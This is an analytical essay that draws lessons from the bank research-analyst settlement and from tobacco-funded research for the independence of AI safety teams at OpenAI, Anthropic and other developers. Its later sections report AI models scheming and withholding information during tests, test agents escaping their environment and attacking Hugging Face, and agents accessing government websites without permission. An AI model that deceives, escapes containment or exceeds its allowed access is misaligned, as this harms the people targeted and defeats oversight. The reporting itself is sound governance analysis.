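Corwin and colleagues think the settlement raised the expected cost of biased research, which depends on how likely regulators are to catch a bank and how much it then loses. They conclude that the industry-wide rules were "largely ineffective" at large non-sanctioned banks. Those rules already kept bankers from supervising analysts or influencing their pay, so the finding is discouraging for anyone planning a partial firewall.

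However, the sanctioned banks faced a stricter firewall, large fines, outside monitors and an obligation to provide independent research at about the same time. The study therefore cannot show how much the firewall, or any other measure, contributed to the improvement.

Some evidence suggests that enforcement matters. *Changes in Analysts' Stock Recommendations Following Regulatory Action Against Their Brokerage* (Call, Sharp and Wong, 2019) found that analysts became less positively biased after regulators acted against their firm. Bias also fell at firms that regulators had not sanctioned. If punishing the 12 banks in the settlement also made other firms more careful, comparing the two groups would underestimate the settlement's effect.

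Publicity could have had a similar effect to fines. The investigations drew attention to the sanctioned banks' research, and their analysts may have become more careful even where no rule applied. But public attention usually fades, so publicity would explain a sudden fall better than a decline that continued until 2009. The difference between old and new analysts also suggests changes inside the banks.

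The regulators did not choose the banks at random. The sanctioned banks were among the largest in the country and may have had more to lose from a scandal. If regulators acted when bias at these banks happened to be unusually high, it would probably have fallen somewhat anyway. But bias was also strong at the non-sanctioned banks, and it persisted there.

Changes in staff may account for part of the fall. Many star analysts left after the rules on pay changed, according to a paper that Hedge Fund Alpha republished as *The Global Settlement, All-Star Analyst Departures And Their Impact*. If the analysts who left were the ones closest to the bankers, the average would improve even if those who stayed behaved no differently. A firewall that drives such analysts away still has an effect, though the bank may lose their expertise.

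Another possible explanation is a change in rating scales. Kadan and colleagues, cited by Piorkowski, found that all the sanctioned banks moved from five rating levels to three. This could reduce measured bias without changing anyone's opinion. An analyst who used to rate a client "strong buy" when the median was "buy" could no longer rate the client above the median. Larocque says the change in scale does not explain the results.

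Researchers have also compared takeovers in the United States with those in Britain and Australia, where the settlement had no direct effect. They measured how much more optimistic affiliated analysts, whose bank was advising a company on a takeover, were than other analysts. Over a 180-day period around the announcement, this extra optimism fell significantly more in the United States. The evidence was mixed for the 90 days before the announcement, when a bank has usually started advising the buyer but the public does not know about the deal. There were also relatively few recommendations by affiliated analysts in Britain and Australia, so this comparison is weaker than the one between American banks.

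### What the review committees achieved

Piorkowski's study is the most useful of the few that isolate one part of the settlement. He examined the committees that had to review rating changes and "material" changes in price targets (analysts' forecasts of a company's share price), if possible before publication. The committees consisted mainly of research managers and excluded investment bankers.

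The settlement did not define "material". The Swiss bank UBS set the threshold at 10%, which made it easy for its analysts to avoid a review. In Piorkowski's example, an analyst who wants to raise a price target from $100 to $115 can first raise it to $105 and later to $115. The increases are 5% and 9.5%, so neither requires approval.

Piorkowski found that UBS analysts did avoid the threshold. After the settlement, the number of changes was abruptly lower just above 10% than just below it, which had not been the case before. Compared with analysts at other sanctioned banks, UBS analysts made about 23% fewer changes above the threshold and 76% more below it. Their total number of changes rose by about 31%, although in 2001 it had already begun to rise faster than at the other banks. Morgan Stanley and Lehman Brothers showed a similar drop at 10%, so Piorkowski inferred that they used the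 same threshold.

The reviews also delayed information. At the three banks with an apparent threshold, analysts' new forecasts came out later after a company's earnings announcement if the change required review. The added delay was about 40% of the sample's average delay, which was eight trading days. The effect was concentrated in cases where earnings were close to expectations, so committees may have moved faster when investors urgently wanted the research. It was also clearer among analysts who had worked at their bank for a long time. The year-by-year estimates are less firm, with a significant delay only in 2005.

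The reviews brought little measurable improvement. Price targets became less optimistic at the sanctioned banks in general, but targets that required review were no less optimistic than targets that did not. Earnings forecasts in the reviewed reports did become somewhat less optimistic, which Piorkowski calls weak evidence of a benefit. A case study he cites found that Morgan Stanley's committee often sent reports back and that this improved them, despite some grumbling. Another case study described a committee that treated reviews as a formality.

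The committees may have been useful despite these results. Piorkowski measured optimism about all companies, not just the banks' clients, so the committees could have reduced affiliation bias in ways he did not test. Banks without a fixed threshold may also have reviewed many large changes. He had data for nine of the 12 banks, and only UBS had published its policy. He asked the banks for their policies and the SEC for the outside monitors' reports, but received neither.

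An AI developer could create the same problem by requiring review only for large changes in a risk rating. A researcher could then avoid review by splitting one change into several small ones. Also reviewing a random sample of smaller changes would discourage this and show whether the reviewed work is any better.

### Why the settlement ended

The parties did not intend all of the settlement's restrictions to be permanent. Subject to Inquiry's *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2010) explains that they expected the SEC to agree to change any term that new rules had not replaced within five years, unless it considered the change contrary to the public interest. The banks first asked for changes in 2009 and 2010. Judge William Pauley approved all of them except one that would have let bankers ask analysts about market and industry trends without a chaperone.

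In 2015 the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that the SEC supervises, adopted Rule 2241 to replace the NASD rule. The banks relied on the new rule when they asked the court in June and December 2025 to end the settlement's remaining restrictions. The SEC announced its consent on 5 December, subject to the court's approval (*Global Research Analyst Settlement*, 2025). On 16 December Judge Jennifer Rochon granted Merrill Lynch's request to end the remaining provisions, according to NYU Law's record. In *Time to Move On*, FINRA's chief executive, Cook, confirms that the court approved the changes to the settlement.

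Cook argues that Rule 2241 deals with the same conflicts as the settlement and covers more firms. It applies to the remaining settlement banks and to more than 250 others. Bankers may not review draft research, supervise analysts or influence their pay, and analysts may not solicit investment banking business. Firms must also maintain information barriers and disclose conflicts prominently. In some respects the rule goes further, for example by covering conflicts unrelated to investment banking.

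The settlement and Rule 2241 differ mainly in how they let research and investment banking communicate. The settlement banned direct contact apart from narrow exceptions, often with a chaperone, while Rule 2241 lets each firm design its own barriers. Ropes & Gray reports that the banks complained the settlement stopped harmless contact. For example, a banker could not ask an analyst for the dial-in details of a public call, or listen silently to an analyst's conversation with a company's managers.

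Supporters also argued that the restrictions made research more expensive and scarcer. SEC commissioner Mark Uyeda called them outdated and costly in a statement reproduced in Markets Media's *SEC Amends Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025), and expected their removal to make more research available. Cook cites a 2022 SEC staff study that found that coverage was shrinking, especially for smaller companies, but he attributes the decline to several factors. Lofchie, in *SEC Directors Defend Expiration of Global Research Analyst Settlement*, criticises the settlement for imposing rules without public comment or a cost-benefit analysis.

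Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, opposed the decision in the *Wall Street Journal*. According to Cook, Levitt focused on the loss of chaperones and gave the example of an analyst at a non-settlement bank who improperly sought business from a company planning to sell shares in 2014. Cook replies that analysts at several settlement banks did the same over the same offering, and that FINRA punished both groups under its own rules. The settlement therefore did not prevent every violation, though one offering is not enough to compare how often violations occurred with and without it.

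Opponents have a stronger argument in the study by Corwin and colleagues, which found that bias persisted at banks subject only to industry-wide rules. However, Rule 2241 is stricter than the rules they studied, so their result does not show that Rule 2241 will fail. Cook points to FINRA's enforcement record but cites no measurement of affiliation bias under the new rule. The end of the settlement allows a new test. If recommendations on clients' shares become more favourable at the former settlement banks but not at banks that were under Rule 2241 all along, the old restrictions were probably still having an effect.

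### What carries over to AI research

The banking test would be hard to repeat at an AI developer because a safety finding usually has nothing to be compared with. Many analysts rate the same company at the same time, and researchers can later check their price targets against the share price. By contrast, a developer's safety team may be the only group that has tested an unreleased model with full access. If the team calls a risk low and no accident follows for a year, it may have been right or lucky.

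A developer could create some of the missing comparisons by giving several outside evaluators the same test records and asking them to rate the risk on a fixed scale before they see the in-house rating. The difference between the in-house rating and the outsiders' median would serve as a relative recommendation. If the in-house unit rated the risk lower than the median in 12 out of 15 cases, that would be a reason to look more closely. But a developer might need years to collect even 15 cases, whereas the researchers who studied the banks had 12 years of recommendations from many analysts. Outsiders who want access to the next model may also be too lenient, which would make the median too favourable, as it may have been at the banks.

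The non-sanctioned banks had to follow binding rules on pay and supervision, but their analysts still favoured clients. A firewall that an AI developer adopts voluntarily is not backed by a court order and need not include an outside monitor or any penalty. The banking evidence gives little reason to expect such a firewall to reduce bias by 81%.

AI developers would find it difficult to copy the settlement's rule on reporting lines. A large bank has several businesses, so it can find a senior executive who has no direct responsibility for investment banking. At a company that mainly sells AI models, almost every senior executive has some responsibility for the product. Bank analysts also have readers outside the firm who pay it trading commissions, partly in return for timely research. A safety unit inside an AI developer usually has no paying readers, which makes its budget easier to cut.

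Limits on contact would disrupt work at an AI developer more than at a bank. An analyst can assess a retailer without speaking to an investment banker, but a safety researcher often needs help from the engineers who built the model. A chaperone at every conversation would slow the research and might lead people to stop asking questions. A more practical rule would leave technical discussions unchaperoned and require a chaperone when product managers want to talk to researchers about an unfinished assessment or its possible effect on a launch.

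## Placing a safety research unit inside an AI developer

An AI developer that sets up its own safety research unit has to decide whom the unit reports to, who sets its budget, who can dissolve it, who approves its papers and whom its staff can appeal to. The bank settlement addressed several of these points for analysts. AI developers have said little publicly about how they handle them, so outsiders learn most from press reports of disputes. Many of those reports concern OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. OpenAI is not necessarily the worst case, because disputes at a company whose staff never talk to reporters would go unreported.

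### Whom the unit reports to

A safety unit can report to a product manager, the head of research, the chief executive or a committee of the board. A unit that reports higher up feels less pressure from launch dates but hears less from the engineers who build the models. A unit under the head of research learns early about new training methods and can test a model while the engineers can still change it. However, the head of research has to deliver better models, so a finding that delays one creates a problem for the unit's own boss.

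OpenAI moved its safety teams into its research organisation in July 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, the company's chief research officer told staff in a memo that the teams would now report to Mia Glaese, who received the new title of VP of Research and Safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving after two years in the post, and Saachi Jain replaced him as interim head. Stan counts this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research lead.

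Glaese's title covers both OpenAI's research and the safety work that can count against releasing its results. She does not run sales, so the conflict is milder than the one the bank settlement addressed by banning shared bosses, but delaying a model still sets back part of her own organisation.

A board committee isn't responsible for delivering a model, but its members work part-time, see mostly what managers send them, and could hardly supervise a research programme from week to week. Large companies often solve the same problem for internal auditors by splitting the reporting line. The chief executive handles the auditors' daily administration, while a board committee appoints and dismisses the chief auditor and meets that person without managers in the room. A safety unit could similarly work under the head of research while a board committee decides on the unit leader's appointment,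 pay and dismissal.

### Who sets the budget and the computing allowance

Research on large models needs computing power as well as salaries. Whoever allocates the computing power can therefore stop a study without refusing it, by putting other work first.

OpenAI's Superalignment team is the best-known example of a safety research unit inside an AI developer. OpenAI founded it in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems far more capable than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). Unnamed sources told Fortune that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never delivered the promised share. Sam Altman, OpenAI's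 chief executive, replied publicly that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it.

Leike's statement is on the record, but the claim about the 20% comes from anonymous sources, and OpenAI has not published figures that would confirm or refute it. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the safety team might have received less than 20% of the company's computing power. Suppose a company with 100 units of computing power promises its safety team 20% of that amount, and delivers it as 5 units a year for four years. If the company's capacity triples every year, the team's share falls from 5% in the first year to less than 0.2% in the fourth.

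A fixed share of current capacity would avoid this problem, but it could leave expensive machines idle in a quiet month, and managers would be tempted to borrow them and slow to return them. Alternatively, the unit could request computing power for each project. This would waste less, but the unit would have to explain its plans to someone who may not want the study done. A developer could combine the two by giving the unit a modest reserve to use without explanation and requiring requests only for large experiments. If the developer also kept a dated list of refused requests, a later reviewer could see which questions had gone unanswered.

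Time can be as scarce as computing power. An October article in Fortune (2024), citing people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI's staff had nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch. A study that follows users for six weeks cannot be done in that time, however much computing power is available. A minimum testing period would help, provided that the product side could not shorten it alone.

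### Who can dissolve the unit

OpenAI has broken up or reorganised several safety teams since 2024.

| Team | Task | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Control of AI far more capable than people | OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024, less than a year after founding it |
| AGI Readiness | Whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for AI that matches people at most intellectual work | OpenAI disbanded it in October 2024 and spread its staff across other teams |
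| Mission Alignment | Keeping models safe and in line with human values | OpenAI dissolved it in February 2026 and reassigned six or seven people |
| Preparedness | Catastrophic risks from models | The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded it in July 2026, which OpenAI denies |

OpenAI gave a different account each time. In 2024 it said it was integrating Superalignment's work more deeply into its research. When Miles Brundage, who led AGI Readiness, left to work on policy outside the industry, OpenAI said it supported his decision. In *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’*, Panda (2026) reports that the company called the end of Mission Alignment a "routine reorganisation". Achiam, who led the team, now studies how AI will affect the world.

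The dispute over Preparedness is partly about words. In *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) first repeated the Financial Times' report and then added OpenAI's reply. A spokesperson said that the team still existed and that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle the separate risks, but Constantin objects that no single team considers them all together anymore. OpenAI would presumably answer that Jain does, but a manager with many other duties is a poor substitute for a dedicated team.

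OpenAI has not replaced Superalignment or AGI Readiness with a separate unit of the same kind. Alignment researchers now work under Glaese. The economists from AGI Readiness moved under the company's new chief economist, and a year later there was a dispute over that group's independence.

There is a good case for spreading safety researchers across teams. They work alongside the people who train the models, can fix problems quickly, and are harder to ignore than a separate team that sends a report at the end. Reorganisations are also common at companies that grow this fast, so closing a safety team does not prove that anyone disliked its findings. The loss of staff is more telling. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people working on the safety of very advanced AI remained. He described those who left as giving up one by one.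 This was his estimate, and OpenAI has not published a count.

Breaking up a team can keep its research from being published even if nobody decides to suppress it. If three researchers working on a study move to three different teams before it is finished, each gets a new manager with new deadlines, and nobody has to finish the paper. The breakup also makes it difficult to compare the unit's findings from one year to the next. A developer could guard against both problems by giving a board committee the sole right to dissolve the unit, and by requiring managers to name someone who will finish or formally close each open study.

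### Who decides what the unit may publish

A developer has good reasons to review its researchers' papers before publication. A paper may contain trade secrets, customers' private data or instructions for an attack, or it may be wrong. But a manager who dislikes a finding can cite the same reasons. The developer's control can range from full approval, where managers can reject a paper without explanation, to a right to remove only specified kinds of information within a deadline. Disputes at Google, OpenAI and Meta show how companies have used such controls, although the evidence varies widely in quality.

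Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had added a review for "sensitive topics". It cited internal web pages on which Google told researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before working on subjects such as face analysis or categories of race and gender. It also cited correspondence in which a senior manager asked researchers writing a paper on recommendation systems to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they need not hide the real challenges. The researchers later removed all references to Google's products from the paper. Eight current and former employees described the process to Reuters, and Google declined to comment.

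The report appeared three weeks after Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, left in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru says Google fired her. Google said it had accepted her resignation and that the paper ignored relevant research. Both could be partly right, since a manager who has a fair scientific objection to a paper may also have been unusually keen to find one. The instruction about tone is better evidence of sponsor influence because it had nothing to do with accuracy or secrets.

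The evidence about Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, comes almost entirely from unnamed people. In April 2025 the Financial Times, which had spoken to seven current and former researchers, reported that the laboratory had tightened its publication rules and could hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. One of them said that DeepMind had stopped a paper that made its Gemini model look worse than a competitor's. The newspaper also reported claims that DeepMind had blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because it might look hostile. Fear of helping or provoking competitors would explain the ChatGPT case better than a wish to hide Gemini's faults. Google DeepMind said that its teams could still publish under the new rules, and a person close to the company added that it routinely publishes research on security flaws.

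OpenAI's case concerns economists rather than people who test models. beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* reprints a December 2025 WIRED article in which four anonymous people said that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on AI's harm to the economy. They said this had contributed to the departure of at least two economists. One of them, Tom Cunningham, left in September 2025 and reportedly wrote to colleagues that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for OpenAI. WIRED had only its sources' description of this message, and Cunningham declined to comment.

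WIRED had a copy of the reply that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, sent to staff. Kwon wrote that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects, but he argued that a company that puts AI into the world has to take responsibility for the outcome and build solutions as well as describe problems. Futurism's *Closed Book* also discusses this passage. According to Briefly's summary of the WIRED article, OpenAI said it had hired a chief economist and widened the team's work to cover AI's uses, benefits and effects on society.

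Kwon's published words do not forbid any paper, so they do not confirm what the anonymous sources said. They do show how research can shift without a ban. An economist who has read the memo and must choose between two studies may well pick job training, where the company can offer a solution, over falling wages, where it has none to offer. The wider remit does not rule out such a shift. If a team that used to write five papers a year on job losses now writes two, along with eight on the benefits of AI, it covers more topics but publishes less about harm.

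The most detailed evidence about in-house research on harm comes from Meta, which develops AI, although the allegations against it concern people's use of its social networks and virtual reality headsets. Current and former employees gave internal documents to the US Congress in 2025, and two former researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified in public that Meta had restricted research on children's safety in virtual reality. According to the Washington Post, the documents included advice to involve lawyers in sensitive research, so that legal privilege would protect it, and to describe findings in vaguer terms. Meta said that the examples were selected to fit a false story and that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in this area since 2022.

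Court filings made public in November 2025 describe a 2020 project in which Meta tested what happened when people stopped using Facebook for a week. Those who stopped reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The plaintiffs, who include American school districts, say that Meta then ended the project and did not publish the result. Meta says it ended the project because the method was flawed. The plaintiffs have an interest in winning their case, but they quote internal documents, so a reader can separate what Meta's staff wrote from the plaintiffs' interpretation. Meta later agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, but this agreement does not establish that the company suppressed research.

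Meta's figure of 180 approved studies does not resolve its critics' concern, because a company could approve that many and still block the few most damaging to it. To judge any of these companies, an outsider would need to know how many drafts researchers submitted, how many the company stopped or changed, and on what grounds. None of them has published such figures.

### Unfavourable findings that developers did publish

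In-house units have also published many findings that their employers might have preferred to keep private. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reported that the company's o3 and o4-mini models sometimes withheld or distorted information relevant to their task. OpenAI's researchers designed the tests with Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. A new training method cut the rate of such behaviour from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The researchers warned that serious failures remained, and that some of the improvement might have come from the models noticing that they were being tested.

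In the same summer, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's released models and published the results. Each company gave a competitor the chance to embarrass it. OpenAI reported on false statements and resistance to misuse, among other topics.

These publications are evidence against the view that in-house research only flatters the employer, but they were less damaging to OpenAI than they may seem. The scheming study also found problems in models from Google and Anthropic, and it included a partial remedy. OpenAI had released GPT-5 before either text appeared and could describe it as an improvement. Publishing a bad result is harder when the model goes on sale next week and the problem has no remedy.

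Two disclosures from 2026 were more painful. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published a technical report in August and let METR, the nonprofit evaluator, conduct its own investigation. Some of OpenAI's safety researchers worked on the case, including Tomek Korbak, who was METR's main technical contact. METR's report revealed how many agents had taken part and how they had coordinated.

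OpenAI could hardly have kept this secret, since Hugging Face had disclosed the attack before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. That explains why OpenAI commented publicly, but not why it let METR look at the evidence. Korbak and two colleagues later described the work with outside investigators as one of OpenAI's proudest achievements, so staff who wanted the facts to come out probably helped, and public pressure must have too.

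The second disclosure concerned an unreleased model. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September because its own researchers had concerns. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against its unauthorised behaviour. A week earlier, the company had paused the training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had, among other things, accessed government websites without permission.

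In this case, the in-house research helped to stop a launch as well as producing a paper. However, the Wall Street Journal reported the delay first, so OpenAI did not have full control over whether the public heard of it. The timing also made the delay easier to admit. Executives were due to meet President Trump the next day to discuss AI, and Altman was already calling for a slowdown across the industry, so OpenAI had less to lose by admitting that it had needed to be careful itself.

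In all four cases, someone outside the company knew about the research or the incident before the company had decided what to publish. Apollo had helped to run one study, Anthropic had run its own tests, Hugging Face had been attacked and a newspaper had found out about the delay. Four well-known cases cannot show that an outsider is necessary for disclosure, and developers regularly publish unflattering test results in system cards without one. But the cases are another reason to lodge a dated list of studies with an outside body, because the list would prevent the company from denying that a study existed, even if it objected to publication.

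### Whom the unit can appeal to

Korbak's work with METR ended in October 2026, when OpenAI fired him and two other safety researchers, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. After losing their jobs, the three appealed to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

Korbak says OpenAI told him that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing its ability to monitor what AI agents think. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Balesni says OpenAI told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies leaking anything. Wang could see an executive's email through access that she had asked the IT department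 to remove. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

OpenAI rejects this account. Its research leaders said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and pointed to its continuing work with outside assessors. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reprints the full reply.

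Outsiders cannot tell who is right without the investigation's findings, but documents could settle one point of disagreement. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while Korbak and colleagues write that the company was still developing its rules during the Hugging Face investigation. A dated copy of the rules would show which ones applied when Korbak spoke to METR. Whoever is right, the dispute may also discourage other staff, since a researcher who cannot tell which conversation led to a colleague losing his job may decide to have fewer such conversations.

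OpenAI's research leaders gave the public reply, and they belong to the same management as the people who fired the three researchers. A useful right of appeal would have let the researchers put their case to someone outside that management before they lost their jobs, with the reasons in writing. Others have since criticised the company's culture. David Robinson, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, explained his departure in The Atlantic, according to Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию*. In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that its culture put growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. However, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a public petition on pacing AI development, which suggests that many of them did not think speaking up was dangerous.

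### What the governing bodies can do

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Under terms OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, the committee oversees safety in the development and release of models. It can require extra safeguards or stop a release. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, one of its newer members, writes in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also says outsiders should judge developers by behaviour and results they can verify.

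Because the committee can stop a release, an unpublished finding could still affect one if the committee hears of it. But the published terms give the committee no specific power to approve research projects, order a paper published or reverse a dismissal. A researcher who thinks a manager has suppressed a study can write to the committee, as the three did, but it may not take up the matter.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is further removed from the research. Anthropic describes it as an independent body of five trustees who have no financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special share that lets it elect four of the seven directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong (loops, 2026), reports that one of those four seats was vacant as of October 2026. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief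 executive able to break a tie. The trust's agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot check how shareholders might change or dissolve the trust.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, describes how the trust would work after a stock market listing. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that the trust could elect and remove a majority of the directors but could not itself dismiss the chief executive. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that the filing explicitly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. The seven founders would together hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees could together overrule the trust.

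Some accounts describe the trust as more powerful. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the trust can stop certain company decisions. *The Filing*, an article on a website for programmers and a weaker source, claims that the trust can request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the reviewers. That would be a real safeguard for the risk reports, but it would not let the trustees publish a study that managers had stopped or protect the person who wrote it. To do either, they would have to persuade or replace the directors, which would be slow.

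Neither body is publicly known to have formal power over what in-house researchers study or publish. Both can influence the people who do have that power, and OpenAI's committee can act directly on a model's release.

### How this compares with the firewall at banks

No AI developer is publicly known to have a firewall comparable to the one regulators imposed on the 12 banks. A company might have stricter internal rules than it has announced, but outsiders could not check whether it followed them. The table compares the main bank rules with the closest arrangements developers have made public.

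| Rule for the banks | Closest known arrangement at an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Research does not report to the commercial side | OpenAI's safety teams report to a VP who is responsible for both research and safety |
| No link between researchers' pay and the commercial side's revenue | None published |
| Senior managers set the research budget without the commercial side | None published |
| A chaperone for talks between researchers and the commercial side | None published |
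| An outside monitor who reports to regulators | Outside assessors at OpenAI, who study models and safeguards rather than the unit's independence |
| A court order | None that covers research or publication |

OpenAI restricts some of its staff's conversations with outsiders. In November 2026 it signed agreements with four groups of assessors, who will have access to some of its internal systems. Only employees approved in advance by OpenAI may discuss the substance of their work freely with Apollo's team, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If anyone else contacts the assessors, they must involve OpenAI first. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationship. The company has reason to protect its secrets, but unlike a bank's chaperone, who protected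 analysts from the people who wanted to sell, this rule makes it harder for a worried researcher to reach someone outside.

A developer could adopt several of the bank rules without a court order. It could keep product managers out of decisions on safety researchers' pay, list in writing the only grounds on which it may stop a paper, and require a decision within 30 days. If managers missed the deadline, the unit could publish. The board committee would hear appeals and report each year how many papers managers had stopped and why. A determined chief executive could still change these rules, but someone would have to sign the decision to do so.

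## Separating the money

The developer still pays the salaries of researchers who work behind a strict firewall. The alternatives to this arrangement differ mainly in who picks the projects and who can end the funding.

| Design | Who picks the projects | Who can end the funding |
|---|---|---|
| Grant programme run by the sponsor | The sponsor's staff, sometimes after outside experts have scored the proposals | The sponsor, usually at the next renewal |
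| Foundation with one sponsor | The foundation, within aims the sponsor has agreed to | The sponsor, unless it has already paid in full |
| Pooled fund with its own selection panel | A panel on which the sponsors do not sit | Each sponsor, for its own share |
| Refusal of sponsor money | The researchers and their other funders | The other funders |

A sponsor's power to end funding can matter even if the sponsor never uses it. Suppose a company pays a university group $2 million a year and decides each December whether to continue. If the group plans to publish a result in October that would embarrass the company, its members may worry about losing their salaries two months later. If the company had paid three years of funding in advance to a trustee, the same result would put only the funding after the third year at risk.

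The most detailed record of these designs comes from the tobacco industry, because lawsuits forced American cigarette companies to release millions of internal documents. Researchers can compare what the companies said publicly about their funding bodies with what they wrote privately. The industry is an extreme case, since its companies spent decades trying to keep a scientific controversy alive. It shows how a determined sponsor can get around a separation, but not how often ordinary sponsors do.

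### Projects chosen by lawyers

In 1954, American tobacco companies founded the body later called the Council for Tobacco Research, saying it would fund independent research on whether smoking causes lung cancer. It had a scientific advisory board of respected researchers, but Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* reports that the board did not review everything the council funded. From 1966, the industry's lawyers made many of the funding decisions. Between 1972 and 1991, the council's "special projects" received at least $14.6 million.

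Law firms that represented tobacco companies also funded research directly. Some of the projects they chose examined whether genes, stress or a low-protein diet contributed to disease. Those are legitimate scientific questions, but the answers could also help a cigarette company in court. In a 1978 memo, the general counsel of the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote that special projects served partly to find scientists who might testify in lawsuits or before legislators.

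### Two ways of choosing projects at one research centre

Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard founded the Center for Indoor Air Research in 1988. Its stated mission was to sponsor objective research on indoor air, including second-hand tobacco smoke. It awarded some grants after a board of scientists reviewed the proposals, and called these projects "peer-reviewed". Tobacco executives on its board of directors awarded the others, which it called "special-reviewed".

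*Industry-funded research and conflict of interest* (Barnes and Bero, 1996) could compare the two methods because one body used both with money from the same companies. The table combines the paper's findings with figures from Bero's later account of the study.

| | Peer-reviewed projects | Special-reviewed projects |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose them | Scientists | Tobacco executives |
| Awards, 1989 to 1993 | $11,209,388 | $4,022,723 |
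| Main subjects | 70% examined pollutants other than tobacco smoke | Almost two-thirds dealt with second-hand smoke |
| Support for the industry's position | Less often | More often |
| Use in arguments against smoking restrictions | Less often | More often |

The executives controlled only about 26% of the money, but their projects were more useful to the industry. Most of these projects measured people's exposure to smoke rather than its effects on health. Bero suggests that the industry wanted such data to support its claim that people breathed too little second-hand smoke to suffer serious harm. The industry's side presented data from two of the projects at hearings on workplace air and from a third at a congressional hearing on smoking in aircraft.

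The comparison partly supports separation. When scientists chose the projects, the sponsor got fewer results it could use, even though it still paid for the research. But the two groups of projects also covered different subjects, and a study of mould or cooking fumes can hardly show that second-hand smoke is harmless.

To see how much this could matter, suppose scientists and executives each choose 100 projects. The scientists choose 30 on second-hand smoke and the executives choose 65, and 60% of the smoke projects in each group support the industry. Then 18 of the scientists' smoke projects support it, compared with 39 of the executives'. The executives' projects look more than twice as favourable overall, even though the smoke research supports the industry equally often in both groups. A fairer test would compare only the projects on second-hand smoke.

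The scientists' choices may also have served the companies. Barnes and Bero suggest that the industry paid for the peer-reviewed projects to gain credibility and good publicity, and to draw attention away from tobacco smoke. The center's pamphlet *Supported Studies* (1990) listed the members of its new scientific board, including an associate dean at the Harvard School of Public Health. In 1992 the center removed the reference to tobacco smoke from its mission statement, and Bero says that its research agenda then moved away from the health effects of second-hand smoke. Even an honest panel could choose only among proposals that fitted the center's remit.

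The topics alone do not prove that the companies intended the research as a diversion. Scientists may have found other pollutants more interesting, and research on those pollutants can be valuable. Later work on internal documents makes the suspicion more plausible. *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Respond to Smoke-Free Policies in Multi-Unit Housing* describes a 1997 draft in which the center listed reasons to fund work on asthma and allergies. The paper concludes that the center used such research to play down the harm of smoke in inner-city homes.

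Some of the center's research was also unreliable. A congressional subcommittee found altered and fabricated data in a study that concluded that good ventilation could keep air clean despite moderate smoking. In an earlier study by the same organisation, the industry's trade association chose the sites where researchers measured smoke. R.J. Reynolds was also closely involved in designing the 16 Cities Study of exposure to smoke, according to *The Tobacco Industry’s Role in the 16 Cities Study*.

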